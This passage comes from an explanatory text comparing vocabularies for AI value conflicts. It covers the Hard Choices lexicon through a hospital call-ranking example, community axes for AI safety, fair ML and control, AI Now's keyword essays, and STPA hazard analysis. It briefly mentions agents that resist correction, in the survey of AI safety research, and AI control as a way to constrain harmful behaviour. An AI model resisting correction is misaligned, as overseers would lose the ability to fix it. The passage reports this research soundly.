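where *w* is a weight between 0 and 1. Suppose that one patient scores 9 for need and 2 for benefit, and another scores 4 for need and 8 for benefit. The first patient's total is 2 + 7*w* and the second's is 8 − 4*w*, so the first goes ahead only if *w* is above 6/11, or about 0.55. Nothing in either patient's records says what *w* should be.

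*The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that such weighting arbitrarily suppresses the difference between values that have no common measure. It draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who thought that some conflicts of value cannot be resolved without a real sacrifice. Dobbe and colleagues are less opposed to weights. They define *hard choices* as situations of value parity in AI development that require people to deliberate "in order to make the options technically commensurable". On this view, the hospital may set *w* if the people concerned have deliberated about it first. Berlin's point still holds, because some patients go without a call at any value of *w*. But with 20 calls for 100 patients, some would go without one even if there were no formula, and the weight is at least a number that people can see and dispute.

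### What the lexicon changes in Chang's ideas

The lexicon borrows Chang's terms but doesn't keep closely to her meanings. It defines parity as a relation between values that are comparable in significance but that nobody can directly measure as better, worse or equal. That would include a case in which one rule is better but nobody can measure the difference. Chang would call that ignorance, and she argues that ignorance is not what makes these choices hard. She also denies that the lack of a common unit makes them hard. There is no unit for comparing apple pie with a lifetime achievement, but anyone can say which contributes more to a life.

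Dobbe and colleagues make a bigger change by writing about groups, where Chang writes about one person weighing two options. They acknowledge this and add that it makes hard choices political, because the people involved have different interests and unequal power. But a group can disagree without anyone in it finding the options on a par. The nurses may be certain that need comes first and the managers equally certain that benefit does. If the options really are on a par, no one has reason to call the hospital's choice a mistake, but in a disagreement like this one, the losing side will think it is a mistake and needs some way to keep saying so. The lexicon uses "hard choice" for both situations, though this kind of disagreement is probably more common in organisations.

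The meaning of "commitment" changes even more. For Chang, a person whose reasons are on a par can commit to one option, for example by putting herself behind the intellectual excitement of a career in philosophy, and this act of will gives her a new reason to choose it. She doesn't have to tell anyone, and she can undo the commitment a moment later. In the lexicon, a *commitment* is a pledge that developers make to stakeholders about how a system will operate, which is closer to what Chang calls a promise. A pledge is much more useful to patients than a private act of will, but it needs its own justification, because Chang's argument that commitments create reasons depends on their being internal.

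Chang also allows that a person may "drift" into one of two options on a par, perhaps because it is easier, without being irrational. A hospital would drift if it left *w* at the value the supplier had set. Patients who had no part in the choice would bear the results, whereas a person who drifts into a career mostly bears them herself. This is a good reason for Dobbe and colleagues to ask more of developers than Chang asks of individuals.

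### Three readings of vagueness

Dobbe and colleagues trace normative indeterminacy to *vagueness* in the specification. The standard illustration of vagueness is the sorites paradox, in which someone removes grains from a heap of sand one at a time and it is hard to say which grain's removal stops it being a heap. Philosophers explain this difficulty in several ways, and Dobbe and colleagues pair three of these explanations with kinds of feedback that AI researchers and their critics already favour.

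| Reading of vagueness | The heap of sand | The follow-up calls | Favoured feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemicism | There is an exact cut-off, even if nobody knows it | There is a right order between need and benefit, which more information may reveal | *Preference learning*: observing what people do and inferring what they want |
| Ontic incomparabilism | Even complete knowledge of the world would not favour one cut-off over another | No scheme can rank need and benefit for everyone | *Refusal*: rejecting the specification as unsuitable |
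| Semantic indeterminism | The cut-off is wherever a community of speakers agrees to put it | Nurses and managers may each use "need" consistently but differently | *Equitable outcomes*: measuring and correcting differences in results between groups |

The main example of preference learning is the computer scientist Stuart Russell's proposal for machines whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences. These machines start out uncertain what those preferences are and learn about them from human behaviour. Dobbe and colleagues object that behaviour can be hard to observe, either because there is little of it or because watching people closely would invade their privacy. Both problems affect the hospital, where most patients go home only once or twice and recording how they behave on the phone would need their consent.

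Refusal has the opposite weakness. Critics who compare facial recognition to plutonium clearly reject it, but Dobbe and colleagues doubt that refusal alone can produce a fairer alternative. If patients refused the calling program, the nurses would still have time for only 20 calls.

Measuring outcomes across groups still requires somebody to decide which groups and outcomes count. The paper's example is the European Commission's 2021 proposal for regulating AI, which called for shared standards but would have let a system's provider work out some technical solutions at its own discretion. The authors conclude that each kind of feedback needs the others.

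These limits are real, but the pairing of philosophical positions with kinds of feedback is loose. The paper quotes Mark Zuckerberg's bet that a mathematical law governs whom and what people care about. The 2019 version used the quotation to illustrate semantic indeterminism, and the 2021 version uses it to illustrate epistemicism. The change is sensible, since an epistemicist would hope to find a hidden law. But if the paper itself first classified the same attitude differently, a hospital committee is unlikely to sort its members' opinions consistently. Holding one of these positions also doesn't commit a person to a particular decision about a system. A manager could believe that there is a right answer about need and benefit and still refuse a program that tries to find it by monitoring phone calls.

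Chang makes a more serious objection to the whole approach in *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?*, where she denies that hard cases are cases of vagueness. If it is vague whether the actor Jason Statham is bald, people can simply stipulate that he is, and nothing remains to settle. In a hard case, an arbitrary stipulation leaves the real question open, which Chang calls "resolutional remainder". The hospital can stipulate that "recently discharged" means within 14 days, and no further question remains about day 15. But if it stipulates by coin toss that need outranks benefit, people can still ask whether need should outrank benefit.

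Chang's other argument concerns a series of choices. A hospital could move from the improved need rule to the benefit rule and later to the original need rule. Each move is between options on a par, but the hospital ends up with one fewer call a day than it started with. Chang thinks that hard cases rationally permit such losses, because people have to be able to change direction, and that the losses would be ruled out if hard cases were cases of vagueness. This is easier to accept for a person who changes career than for a hospital that has to explain the lost call to its patients.

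Chang says that most philosophers who write on the subject disagree with her and think that hard cases are vague. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, attacks another of her arguments for parity. That argument starts with two comparable options and changes one of them in small steps. If no single small step can make the options impossible to compare, then they must still be comparable after many steps. Elson replies that "comparable" is itself vague, so the argument is no safer than arguing that a heap remains a heap however many grains someone removes. Chang answers that "comparable" could be vague only if one of the relations it covers, such as "better than", were vague too.

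Dobbe and colleagues could side with either camp, but they draw on both. They explain indeterminacy by vagueness, and they describe the resulting choices with a concept that Chang uses to replace vagueness. In the 2019 version, they say that they use her theory as a lens and don't claim that it is the superior position. The hospital can still use the test of stipulation from this dispute. If a committee can set a cut-off by fiat and the argument ends, the problem was probably a vague word, but if people keep arguing, a sharper definition won't settle the matter.

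### Dissent as feedback

With all three kinds of feedback in the table, patients who disagree with the rule may have no opportunity to propose a different one. They can show their preferences through their behavior, decline the whole program or appear in its statistics. Dobbe and colleagues therefore add dissent, following Anderson, who argues that a majority needs dissent to keep its decisions experimental, so that people treat a policy as possibly mistaken.

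The lexicon defines *dissent* as purposive feedback that lies outside the distribution of previous inputs and challenges the grounds for consensus on the specification. The idea of lying outside a distribution comes from machine learning, where models often do badly on data unlike their training data. For example, a patients' group might tell the hospital that it should not deny anyone a call because a program predicts they will benefit less from it. The calling program has fields for need, benefit and whether the patient picked up, but none for an objection to the ranking, so the objection has to reach people who can change the program.

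The definition is clever but slightly wrong. If 500 patients make the same objection over a year, by the end it resembles earlier inputs, but it is surely still dissent, and it has more support than at the start. It is dissent because it challenges the specification, and its novelty only explains why a model would miss it.

Dissent also needs someone who has to listen. The closest term for this is *machine politics*, which Dobbe and colleagues define in the journal version of their paper as deliberation about hard choices, particularly among parties with power over how to resolve them. Their June 2021 preprint used the term "politics of hard choices" and included parties "having or seeking power". The later wording puts less emphasis on patients who want a say and don't yet have one. This seems to be an editing accident, since the rest of the paper argues for including them, but the earlier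 definition is the better one to borrow.

### Four practices and their dilemmas

The second half of the paper turns the lexicon into a framework of four "cybernetic practices", each with its own dilemma. Developers cycle through the practices with no fixed starting point, and return to the specification whenever they face a hard choice.

A **sociotechnical specification**, the closest of these terms to a first step, defines whom a system is meant to serve, what it is for, and how people will evaluate it and hold it accountable. Writing one poses a dilemma between *inclusion*, which means hearing enough people for the result to be legitimate, and *resolution*, which means ending up with requirements that somebody can build. If a hospital planning a calling system consults only nurses, patients may reject the outcome, but if it consults everyone about everything, the system won't be making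 calls this year.

To keep the task manageable, Dobbe and colleagues propose resolving in advance only the indeterminacies that would prevent the system from working, and leaving the rest to the people involved. The calling program can't rank anyone without some rule on need and benefit, so the hospital has to settle that first, but what a nurse says during a call can be settled later. This approach is practical, though it gives a lot of influence to whoever decides what "working" means. If it only means producing a list every morning, a program that never calls patients who speak no English would work.

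**Featurization** is the choice of what the model can represent. An *underfeaturized* model omits factors that people might want to argue about, while a *misfeaturized* model includes factors it shouldn't or represents them badly. For example, whether a patient lives alone probably matters to both need and benefit, but if the model has no field for it, nobody can ask for it to count. Adding the field means collecting information that some patients would rather keep private, and the field may miss a patient who lives with a husband sicker than she is.

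Complexity raises the same dilemma. A deep learning model may predict better, but the hospital may prefer a simpler one that it can explain to a patient who complains. Developers should also be willing to disqualify a feature that improves prediction but is wrong for the setting. If people continue to object to the whole design, the authors want developers to still have the option of not building the system.

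**Optimization** covers training and tuning the model and deciding how to judge whether it is safe enough to use. Its dilemma is between *verification* and *validation*, two terms the paper confuses. Engineers usually explain verification as checking "did we build the system right?", meaning according to its specification, and validation as checking "did we build the right system?", meaning one that meets people's needs. The journal version starts with the usual meanings, defining verification as checking whether the system meets its specifications and validation as checking how it performs in its real context. But it then adds "was the right system built" in brackets under verification and "was the system built right" under validation, and it puts the question of whether the system meets users' needs under verification. The 2019 version and the preprint also reverse the two phrases, so this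 was not a misprint in the journal.

The mistake could cause trouble in practice. Suppose the supplier delivers a program that ranks patients by need, as the contract requires, but the hospital should have asked for a ranking by benefit. An engineer would say the program passed verification but failed validation. A manager who learned the terms from the bracketed phrases could read "verified" in the supplier's report and conclude that the hospital had bought the right program. It is safer to use the usual engineering meanings than the bracketed ones.

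A safe system needs both verification and validation, so they compete only for the team's time. The paper warns that laboratory data never fully captures the setting where a system is used, and that developers give too little attention to how the system interacts with its human operators. It asks engineers to practice what it calls stewardship, dividing their effort according to what is urgent for the people affected rather than by abstract measures of accuracy.

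**Integration** concerns the system in use, and its dilemma is between *exit* and *voice*. Exit means people can leave the system without penalty, and voice means they can propose changes and get an answer. Consumers mostly rely on exit and citizens on voice. Dobbe and colleagues want administrators to provide both, so that anyone can leave but enough people stay because they expect to be heard. They add that voice matters more where leaving has become difficult, as with large social media platforms.

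The hospital is in a similar position. A patient can ask it not to call, but this exit is of little use to someone who wants a call and ranks 21st. That patient needs voice, such as a number to ring or a seat on the committee that sets *w*. The paper's own example of voice is a standard user agreement that a facial recognition provider could give its contractors, who must pass it on to anyone whose data the system uses. This example is weak because the agreement would tell people what is happening to them without giving them a way to reply.

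### The lexicon on a real dispute

Dobbe and colleagues call the framework a conceptual depiction and report no trial of it with a development team. The closest they come to one is a worked case in the 2019 version, which they left out of the journal article. It concerns Rekognition, a facial recognition service that Amazon sold to businesses and public bodies. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Rekognition to compare members of Congress with a data set it had built from publicly available arrest photos. The system falsely matched some members, 40 per cent of whom were people of colour. The ACLU concluded that the service was unsafe for uses such as policing. Amazon replied that the ACLU had set the confidence threshold, the score above which the system reports a match, lower than Amazon recommended for a high-risk task.

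Part of this dispute is about uncertainty in the lexicon's later sense. Anyone with the data can find out how many false matches each threshold produces, and for whom. But Dobbe and colleagues argue that the two sides also judged safety by different standards. Amazon asked whether the system worked as it had agreed with its customers, while the ACLU asked whether it protected members of the public, who had made no such agreement, and choosing a threshold does not settle which standard should apply.

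The paper then follows the dispute through three stages of development. At the design stage, Amazon could have built in limits on use or let the algorithm extract whatever signals improved its accuracy. At the training stage, it offered customers a slider for the threshold, with advice on how to set it for different tasks. The paper questions whether this was enough to show agreement among everyone concerned, and notes that some of the thresholds look arbitrary. At deployment, a regulator could treat the service as a private product, with private certificates that list the forbidden features and uses of data, or as something closer to a public utility, with legal guarantees for the people whose faces it scans.

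This analysis adds to the argument over the threshold by identifying decisions that nobody had clearly made. But it is limited evidence for the lexicon, because the authors chose the case after both sides had published their positions, and someone without the lexicon might have noticed the same conflict between customers and the public. A better test would be whether a team that used the terms during design noticed such a conflict before the ACLU did.

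Value-learning researchers had accepted part of the criticism before the lexicon appeared. The 2019 version cites Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, who wrote in 2018 that some misspecification of a machine's goals is unavoidable and that outside social institutions have to help resolve it. It also cites Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, who proposed recruiting social scientists. Gilbert worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, whose *Tom Gilbert Article to Appear in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) announced the paper without disputing it. The remaining dispute is whether institutions supply one more thing for the machine to learn, or whether people have to keep making the decision themselves. Dobbe's later work, including his 2025 criticism of the *International AI Safety Report*, relies more on system safety than on parity.

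Chang thinks that machines should be able to recognise hard choices, and should then stop and wait for a human to decide. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) describes her proposal but takes a different view of such choices, and does not accept that picking arbitrarily is wrong in all of them. If two patients are on a par for the last call of the day, a coin toss seems harmless enough, but tossing a coin to choose between need and benefit would be hard to explain.

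Chang's proposal also changes when people make the decision. In the Hard Choices framework, people argue mainly about the rule, and one decision about *w* then settles thousands of calls. Under Chang's proposal, a nurse would decide the close cases each morning, with the patients' names in front of her. She might notice something the program has no field for, but she couldn't keep up with a system that makes a thousand decisions a minute. With 20 calls a day, the hospital could use both approaches.

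## Terms for comparing how communities speak about AI

The hospital's nurses and managers disagree about whom to call, but at least they know it. Research communities can miss a disagreement, because they use the same words ("safe", "fair", "aligned") for different things and mostly write for their own members. Dean, Gilbert and colleagues (2021), in *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research*, proposed a lexicon for comparing such communities. Gilbert also co-wrote the Hard Choices lexicon. They tried the new one on three fields:

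- **AI safety** grew out of the fear that AI systems could become capable of endangering people and society at large.
- **Fair machine learning** (fair ML) studies models whose decisions treat some people worse than others. Interest grew after the news organisation ProPublica reported racial inequalities in software that courts used before trial.
- **Human-in-the-loop autonomy** designs robots and other automated systems, such as traffic signals, that have to work around people. It draws on control theory, the mathematics of steering a changing system. Dean and colleagues admit that treating this work as one field is somewhat speculative.

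They advise against taking the three names too seriously. Members of all three communities broadly agree that a good system is safe, fair and able to run without constant supervision, but they differ over what to include in the mathematics and what to take for granted.

### The four axes

| Axis | AI safety | Fair ML | Human-in-the-loop autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value: what makes a system good | Epistemic alignment | Distributive guarantees | Precise control |
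| Optimization: how the system relates to the world around it | Mechanism design | Classification | Reachability |
| Consensus: how people agree on risks, and who takes part | Forecasting | Debate | Certification |
| Failure: what protects people if the design is inadequate | Provable benefit | Contestability | Stability |

On the value axis, *epistemic alignment* means that a system treats human preferences as uncertain and learns them by observing people. Designers build a machine that can learn what is valuable instead of specifying it themselves, but this doesn't help where norms are indeterminate, because there is nothing to learn. *Distributive guarantees* are promises about who gets what, such as equal error rates for two groups. They translate standards that institutions already rely on into mathematics. *Precise control* means knowing which part of a task belongs to the machine and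 which to people, and keeping the machine within safe limits where the two meet. For example, a self-driving car might yield to human drivers at a four-way stop, which takes longer but lets them predict what it will do.

Dean and colleagues use road traffic to explain the optimization axis too. *Mechanism design* is a branch of game theory in which the designer chooses an outcome, then sets incentives that lead everyone to it. An AI safety researcher might model the entire roadway and give all road users reasons to behave as the model requires. *Reachability* is a calculation of every state a system could get into from its present one. A control engineer takes the laws of motion as fixed and steers so that the car cannot enter a state in which it crashes. *Classification* means sorting cases into categories, usually one decision at a time. Fair ML researchers tend to accept the institution's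 task, such as deciding who gets a loan, and correct how it sorts cases. With cars, they might care more about recording crashes and assigning responsibility than about making crashes rarer.

AI safety builds consensus through *forecasting*, in which well-known researchers estimate when machines will reach some ability, often many years ahead. Fair ML relies on *debate* among computer scientists, lawyers and social scientists. It also values the testimony of people with little power, since harmful technology often reaches them first. Aerospace uses *certification*, in which regulators and companies agree on a specification and seldom reopen it. Boeing's 737 MAX-8 shows that such an agreement can be wrong.

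The entries for failure name safeguards against it. *Provable benefit* is a mathematical assurance that an agent will serve people's interests even in situations its designers never considered. *Contestability* means people can challenge a system's decisions and get the system changed. *Stability* means a system returns to a desired state after a disturbance.

The terms in a row can be of different kinds. For example, mechanism design is a theory, classification is a task, and reachability is a calculation. Dean and colleagues want others to extend the comparison to fields such as cybersecurity, but anyone who adds a column will have to guess what kind of term belongs in it.

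### Robustness and resiliency

Dean and colleagues divide failure into *robustness*, how likely a system is to fail, and *resiliency*, whether it can fail safely. A drone whose motors almost never stop is robust. If it can still land gently with a dead motor, it is also resilient. In Dobbe's aviation example, weather forecasts are not very robust, but flying is resilient to their errors. (Many machine-learning papers use "robustness" more narrowly, for a model that performs well on noisy or hostile inputs.)

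Engineers describe human-in-the-loop autonomy as reducing both the chance of a failure and the damage it does. They divide a system into parts, make each part unlikely to fail, and add spares so that a single failure does little damage. If each of two batteries fails on one flight in 1,000, and the failures are independent, both fail on one flight in a million. But a hard frost could weaken both batteries at once, which would make the one-in-a-million estimate far too low.

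Fair ML researchers concentrate on resiliency. People contest what "fair" means, so these researchers expect some failure and want a system that the people it affects can correct. If nobody can correct it safely, they may refuse to use it at all. As described in 2021, AI safety researchers concentrate on robustness, because an agent with the right objective should avoid trouble by itself. If that fails, the remaining remedy is an off-switch, which would be unsafe for a drone flying above a crowd.

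### The consumer drone

Drones are also the paper's worked case. Suppose a company wants to deliver parcels with drones that steer themselves and recognise people by camera.

The control engineers would put the drone, its surroundings and the people nearby into their model. They would count a crash as failure, whether a broken part or a bad algorithm caused it. They would recommend a controller with a numerical guarantee against hitting anyone, and an official certificate that specifies which guarantees it needs. Certification has to keep up with how drones are used, as when the American aviation regulator changed its rules to permit delivery at night.

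AI safety researchers would model the drones' goals and the long-term behaviour of whole swarms, and pay less attention to individual steering commands. For them, failure would mean large numbers of dangerous drones whose intentions nobody had modelled well. The paper's example is the film *Slaughterbots*, in which drones decide for themselves to attack people. These researchers would forecast such risks before deployment and try to rule them out permanently.

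Fair ML researchers would look at the cameras, the data behind them and the norms of the places where the drones fly. They would count it as a failure if the software misidentified one group more often than another, or if the drones extended surveillance of people the authorities already watch closely. They might recommend better data and algorithms that correct for bias, and would ideally bring the affected people into the discussion after something had gone wrong. If they thought no correction could make the surveillance acceptable, they would recommend against using the drones for it.

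Differences in timing matter as much as differences in subject. A company that consulted only control engineers could have certified drones flying before anyone asked about the cameras. But the case is only a thought experiment. Dean and colleagues inferred these positions from each field's publications and report no interviews with its members, some of whom would surely object to the column describing their field.

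### How the portrait of AI safety has aged

In 2021, Dean and colleagues described AI safety as a nascent field with no independent conference. The field is no longer small. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, searched 12 conferences from 2020 to 2025 and found 2,874 papers whose keywords concerned only safety, 2,959 that concerned only ethics and 609 that mixed the two. Their list includes a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, which is at least close to being an AI safety conference.

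The entry for failure is more out of date. Roytburg and Miller describe a field that examines the inner workings of models, attacks them to find faults and tests them on benchmarks, which is very different from proving that they are beneficial. They also list "AI control", which means constraining a system's harmful behaviour. Control is useful when alignment has failed, so it is work on resiliency, which Dean and colleagues said AI safety did not explicitly pursue.

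*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) also shows little sign of the idea that a designer's job is finished once the machine can learn what people want. It covers only technical research, but it describes technical solutions as "necessary" and "not sufficient" for the safety of general-purpose AI, and recommends making them part of wider risk management.

*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 papers and sorted them by the risks they address. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers in data, and the next largest with a lack of monitoring. The smallest dealt with "undesirable behavior", which includes agents that resist correction, although this category is much closer to what Dean and colleagues had described.

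Part of this mismatch comes from the dispute over what "AI safety" covers, and it doesn't show that views in the field changed. The search ended in November 2023 and covered papers with "safe", "robust" or "align" in their titles, abstracts or keywords. Searching for "robust" will find many papers about noisy data. The search also left out the online forums where much of the community in the 2021 portrait writes. Harding and Kirk-Giannini still find influential definitions that put catastrophic or long-term risks first.

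The safety and ethics communities in the table have not merged either. Roytburg and Miller report that, among authors with at least two papers, 83.1 per cent of collaborations stay within safety or within ethics. Five per cent of papers account for more than 85 per cent of the connections between the two. However, the same study classifies 51 per cent of these authors as mixed, so many researchers evidently use some of both vocabularies, even if they seldom write with people from the other community.

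### Seven meanings of "alignment"

Dean and colleagues give each community one entry per axis. A single entry can leave out a lot, as *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (Dönmez and Falenska, July 2026) shows. This survey covers research on language technology and uses "sociotechnical alignment" to mean work on making AI behaviour socially desirable.

The researchers started with about 34,000 English abstracts published between 2022 and 5 August 2025 in the ACL Anthology, an archive of computational linguistics papers. They kept the 1,089 papers that matched at least two of seven keywords, such as "alignment", "moral" and "preferences". Software grouped these by topic, and removing groups on unrelated subjects, such as medical applications, left 790. Three master's students then read the titles and abstracts and judged that 497 papers were about alignment and that 291 of those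 had a social side. Excluding ten that covered more than text left 281.

The students first practised on 100 papers and discussed their disagreements. Their agreement on which papers were about alignment rose from 0.55 to 0.80 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Agreement on the social side rose less, from 0.57 to 0.73, so it is somewhat uncertain which papers belong in the collection.

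Another program then sorted the 281 abstracts into ten topics, which Dönmez and Falenska combined into seven meanings of alignment:

| What "alignment" means in practice | Papers |
|---|---|
| Optimising for preferences, usually people's ratings of answers | 75 |
| Compatibility with values, morals or cultural norms | 66 |
| Measuring and reducing bias | 45 |
| Keeping to safety constraints, even when users try to get round them | 32 |
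| Fitting a particular user or situation | 25 |
| Carrying aligned behaviour over to other languages | 21 |
| Staying factual and consistent in conversation | 17 |

The 32 papers on safety constraints are those whose abstracts were mainly about that topic. When the students labelled papers by hand, with several labels allowed per paper, they marked 62 as about safety. Their most common label was "underspecified", which they gave to 69 papers because it was unclear from the abstract what behaviour the researchers wanted.

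Dönmez and Falenska conclude that the field lacks conceptual precision more than it lacks methods. They separate an *alignment target*, the behaviour researchers want, from a *normative concept*, the reason for calling it desirable. If a hospital's chatbot refuses to change a patient's dose, the refusal is the target. The reason might be a professional norm that only clinicians change doses, or that patients said they preferred it. If patients changed their minds, only the professional norm would still support the refusal.

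Many of the papers leave out the reason or treat "values" as if they were a kind of behaviour. Researchers working on safety constraints often take their standards from existing data sets without checking whether those standards suit another population. Dönmez and Falenska want researchers to state what they are aligning, to what and for whom, and to base words like "values" on an established social science theory. They accept that this would not settle which values should take priority.

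The diagnosis is convincing for the 66 papers on values, morals and culture, because the surveyors read all of them closely. They read only selected papers from the other groups, where a paper with an "underspecified" abstract may give the missing detail in its main text. They also left "norm" out of their keywords because it had produced too many irrelevant matches, so they may have missed papers that use only that term. The label "sociotechnical" is mostly the surveyors' own, since the word appeared in only four of the archive's abstracts from the years they searched.

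### AI Now's essays

All these comparisons start with words that researchers already use. To find different ones, the AI Now Institute, an independent research body, issued an open call in January 2021 for essays about keywords, which became the collection *A New AI Lexicon*. Noopur Raval and Amba Kak, who wrote the call, argued that even critics of AI tend to take European and American laws and infrastructure as their starting point. They doubted that words like "fairness" and "accountability" mean the same things in the global South, or always mean much there.

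The call, inspired by *Keywords*, the critic Raymond Williams's project on contested words, asked for 1,000 to 1,500 words on an existing or missing keyword. Raval and Kak received more than 130 pitches and chose over 40 essays. They wanted several authors to write about the same keyword in very different ways.

In *One understanding of algorithmic discrimination in China*, Ahmed explains the Chinese term *dà shùjù shā shú*, or "big data swindling", to English readers. *Shā shú* is an older expression for taking advantage of someone close to you. The newer phrase applies it to a company that knows you through your purchase history and uses that knowledge to charge you more. Around 2018, Chinese users began posting screenshots of the different prices that travel and shopping apps showed them. In a 2019 survey by the Beijing Consumer Association, 57 per cent of respondents said they had experienced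 big data swindling. The companies attributed the price differences to discounts for new users and changes in stock.

The term describes a wrong that a standard fairness test could miss. If a company overcharged loyal customers of every group, a test that compares prices by race or sex might not detect this. Ahmed also points out that prices based on someone's phone or location may indirectly reflect their wealth, yet the Chinese debate rarely covers how the practice affects the poorest users. According to Sixth Tone's *China Targets the Algorithms That Made Loyal Shoppers Pay More* (2026), several government agencies announced rules against the practice on 7 January 2026. Chinese shoppers had made the term popular well before AI Now's essay.

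The other entry redefines "existential risk", a term from AI safety. Singh and Vale, in *Existentially Adverse Outcomes from AI in the Global South*, object that the term usually suggests a sudden catastrophe for all of humanity. They argue that a danger also depends on how exposed and vulnerable people are, and that AI already creates existential hazards for people in the Global South through weapons, lost work and environmental damage. They cite a report that chatbot use in call centres had risen from under 10 per cent before the pandemic to almost 25 per cent, and warn that such changes will probably leave large parts of local populations without an income.

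Their point about vulnerability is good, since losing a job is more dangerous in a country with little social support. But the essay doesn't support their claim that these risks are as great as the feared future ones. They borrow the philosopher Nick Bostrom's category of "flawed realization", in which humanity reaches technological maturity in a way that is dismally and irremediably flawed. Widespread misery would be dismal, but they would also have to show that nobody could remedy it. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2025), in *AI going rogue?*, make a more modest case for moving attention from the worst imaginable outcome to how AI is embedded in society.

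### What each format is good for

AI Now's collection is hardly a lexicon in the sense this subject usually needs, because its terms were not defined to be used together. Some editors prefer it that way. CREAM, a university research centre, wrote in its call for a similar collection, the *Lexicon of Generative AI*, that a comprehensive set of definitions would be impossible, and less useful than seeing how people understand the terms.

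The four axes make gaps easier to find, because every community has to answer the same questions. In the drone case, a reader can see that the control engineers plan for a dead motor but say little about surveillance. But each column needs updating when its field changes, and a community only gets one if it has a literature to summarise, so call-centre workers would not have a column. An essay can start with their situation and a word that no researcher had thought to include, though it also lets Singh and Vale redefine "existential" without anyone in AI safety having to accept or answer the new meaning.

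The two formats can work together. On the value axis, "big data swindling" sets a company's wish to charge what each customer will pay against the belief that loyal customers should not pay extra. On the optimization axis, the system has to include the third parties that mine payment histories, as well as the app. On the consensus axis, agreement came slowly, through screenshots, a consumer survey and eventually regulators. Customers were worst off on the failure axis, because hidden pricing made it almost impossible to defend their rights in court, according to the Beijing survey. None of the four entries would explain why the practice felt like a betrayal, but the Chinese phrase does.

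## Terms for hazards and how they are controlled

The vocabulary of system safety is better suited to showing who could have prevented a wrong, and at what point, than the phrase "big data swindling", which only names the wrong. People using this vocabulary start with an outcome they want to avoid and work back through the decisions that could lead to it. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) teaches it to engineers through System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding hazards before an accident happens.

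Older methods mostly treat an accident as a chain of failures, such as a tank that corrodes, weakens and bursts. Leveson (2004) warned that a model of accidents can act as a filter, leading investigators to consider only the events that fit it. The handbook describes a case that a search for failures would miss, because every device worked as designed. A car rental company in Washington State had installed an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with its engine off. When the cars travelled by ferry, the ferry's motion triggered the devices, and the cars were stuck on board until enough tow trucks arrived.

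### One loop for a person, a program and an office

STPA treats safety as a problem of control. A *controller* sends *control actions*, such as commands, to a process and gets *feedback* about the results. Its *process model* is its picture of the current state of things, and its *control algorithm* is how it chooses an action. For a person, these are a mental model and a set of procedures or habits, while for a program they are stored values and code.

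Thomas (2020), in *STPA intro*, draws this loop for a pilot who raised an aircraft's nose at low airspeed because he believed that thrust was increasing or would increase to match. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, draws it for the computer of a spacecraft landing on Mars. The landing legs vibrated as they unfolded, the sensors registered the vibration as a touchdown, and the computer shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface. Both actions would have made sense if the controller's model of the situation had been correct.

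An office's understanding of events is spread across files, reports and people's heads, but it can be wrong in the same way. The handbook's sample chart of an engineering company shows four departments at the same level that are supposed to coordinate projects, with nobody responsible for making sure they do. Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* applies the method to the approval and withdrawal of the drug Vioxx.

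A shared vocabulary for people and machines makes it easier to consider correcting human errors by changing the machine. At the University of Graz, pilots kept breaking the brake pedals of a flight simulator, though the same pedals survived in the real aircraft. A real aircraft dips its nose slightly as it stops, but the simulator did not reproduce this, so the pilots kept pressing. The best solution was to add the missing feedback, rather than blame the pilots, retrain them or buy stronger pedals.

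An obvious objection to treating people as components is that they have purposes of their own, as the coal miners did. Leveson and Thomas partly allow for this. They write that a control structure "does not assume obedience" and accept that someone may disregard a command for a good reason. Still, their loop includes what a person believes and how she decides, but has no separate place for what she wants.

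### Losses, hazards and constraints

Suppose a benefits office pays housing benefit to 40,000 households. Every night, a program gives each claim a fraud score from 0 to 100, and caseworkers examine the claims that score above 80. They can suspend payment while they investigate.

STPA begins with the *losses* that stakeholders find unacceptable. They can include damage to reputation or a leak of information as well as injury and death. The benefits office might list three:

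- **L-1:** A household loses its home or goes hungry.
- **L-2:** The public loses money to fraud.
- **L-3:** People who need help stop claiming it.

A *hazard* is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions around it are bad enough. At a nuclear power plant, the release of radioactive material is a hazard, but the wind that carries it towards a town is not, because the engineers can't control the wind. At the benefits office, stopping a household's benefit is a hazard because the office controls whether that happens. The household's landlord is a condition the office can't control. One household may get through a month without benefit because its landlord is patient, while another faces eviction.

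"The score is wrong" would be a poor choice of hazard because it is only one possible cause of a wrongly stopped payment. If the office started there, it would examine the program and might never look at its letters or its caseworkers' hours. "Unsafe suspension" would also be a poor choice, because the list of hazards is supposed to define "unsafe".

Each hazard then becomes a *safety constraint* when the analyst inverts it:

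| Hazard | Losses | Safety constraint |
|---|---|---|
| H-1: The office withholds benefit from an entitled household | L-1, L-3 | The office must not withhold benefit from an entitled household |
| H-2: The office pays a household that is not entitled | L-2 | The office must not pay a household that is not entitled |
| H-3: A household under suspicion cannot find out why or reply | L-1, L-3 | A household under suspicion must be able to find out why and reply |

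Constraints can also apply when prevention fails. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) write these as "if-then" statements in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*. For example, if the office withholds benefit from an entitled household, then it must discover the mistake and pay before the next rent is due.

Inverting the hazards into constraints is easy, but satisfying those constraints may not be. Air traffic controllers can usually satisfy theirs by spacing aircraft out, but the office often doesn't know who is entitled, so whatever it does with a doubtful claim could break one of the first two constraints. STPA lets stakeholders rank their losses, but it doesn't settle disagreements about the ranking. According to the handbook, management, regulations or customers may define the losses, and a claimant is not exactly any of these. The office would need something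 like the sociotechnical specification of the Hard Choices framework before it could trust its list of losses.

### The control structure

The next step is to describe who controls whom in a *control structure*, where authority runs downwards and feedback runs upwards. The ministry gives the office's managers rules, a budget and a savings target. The managers give caseworkers a score threshold, a procedure and a number of cases to close each week. The caseworkers suspend and resume payments to households.

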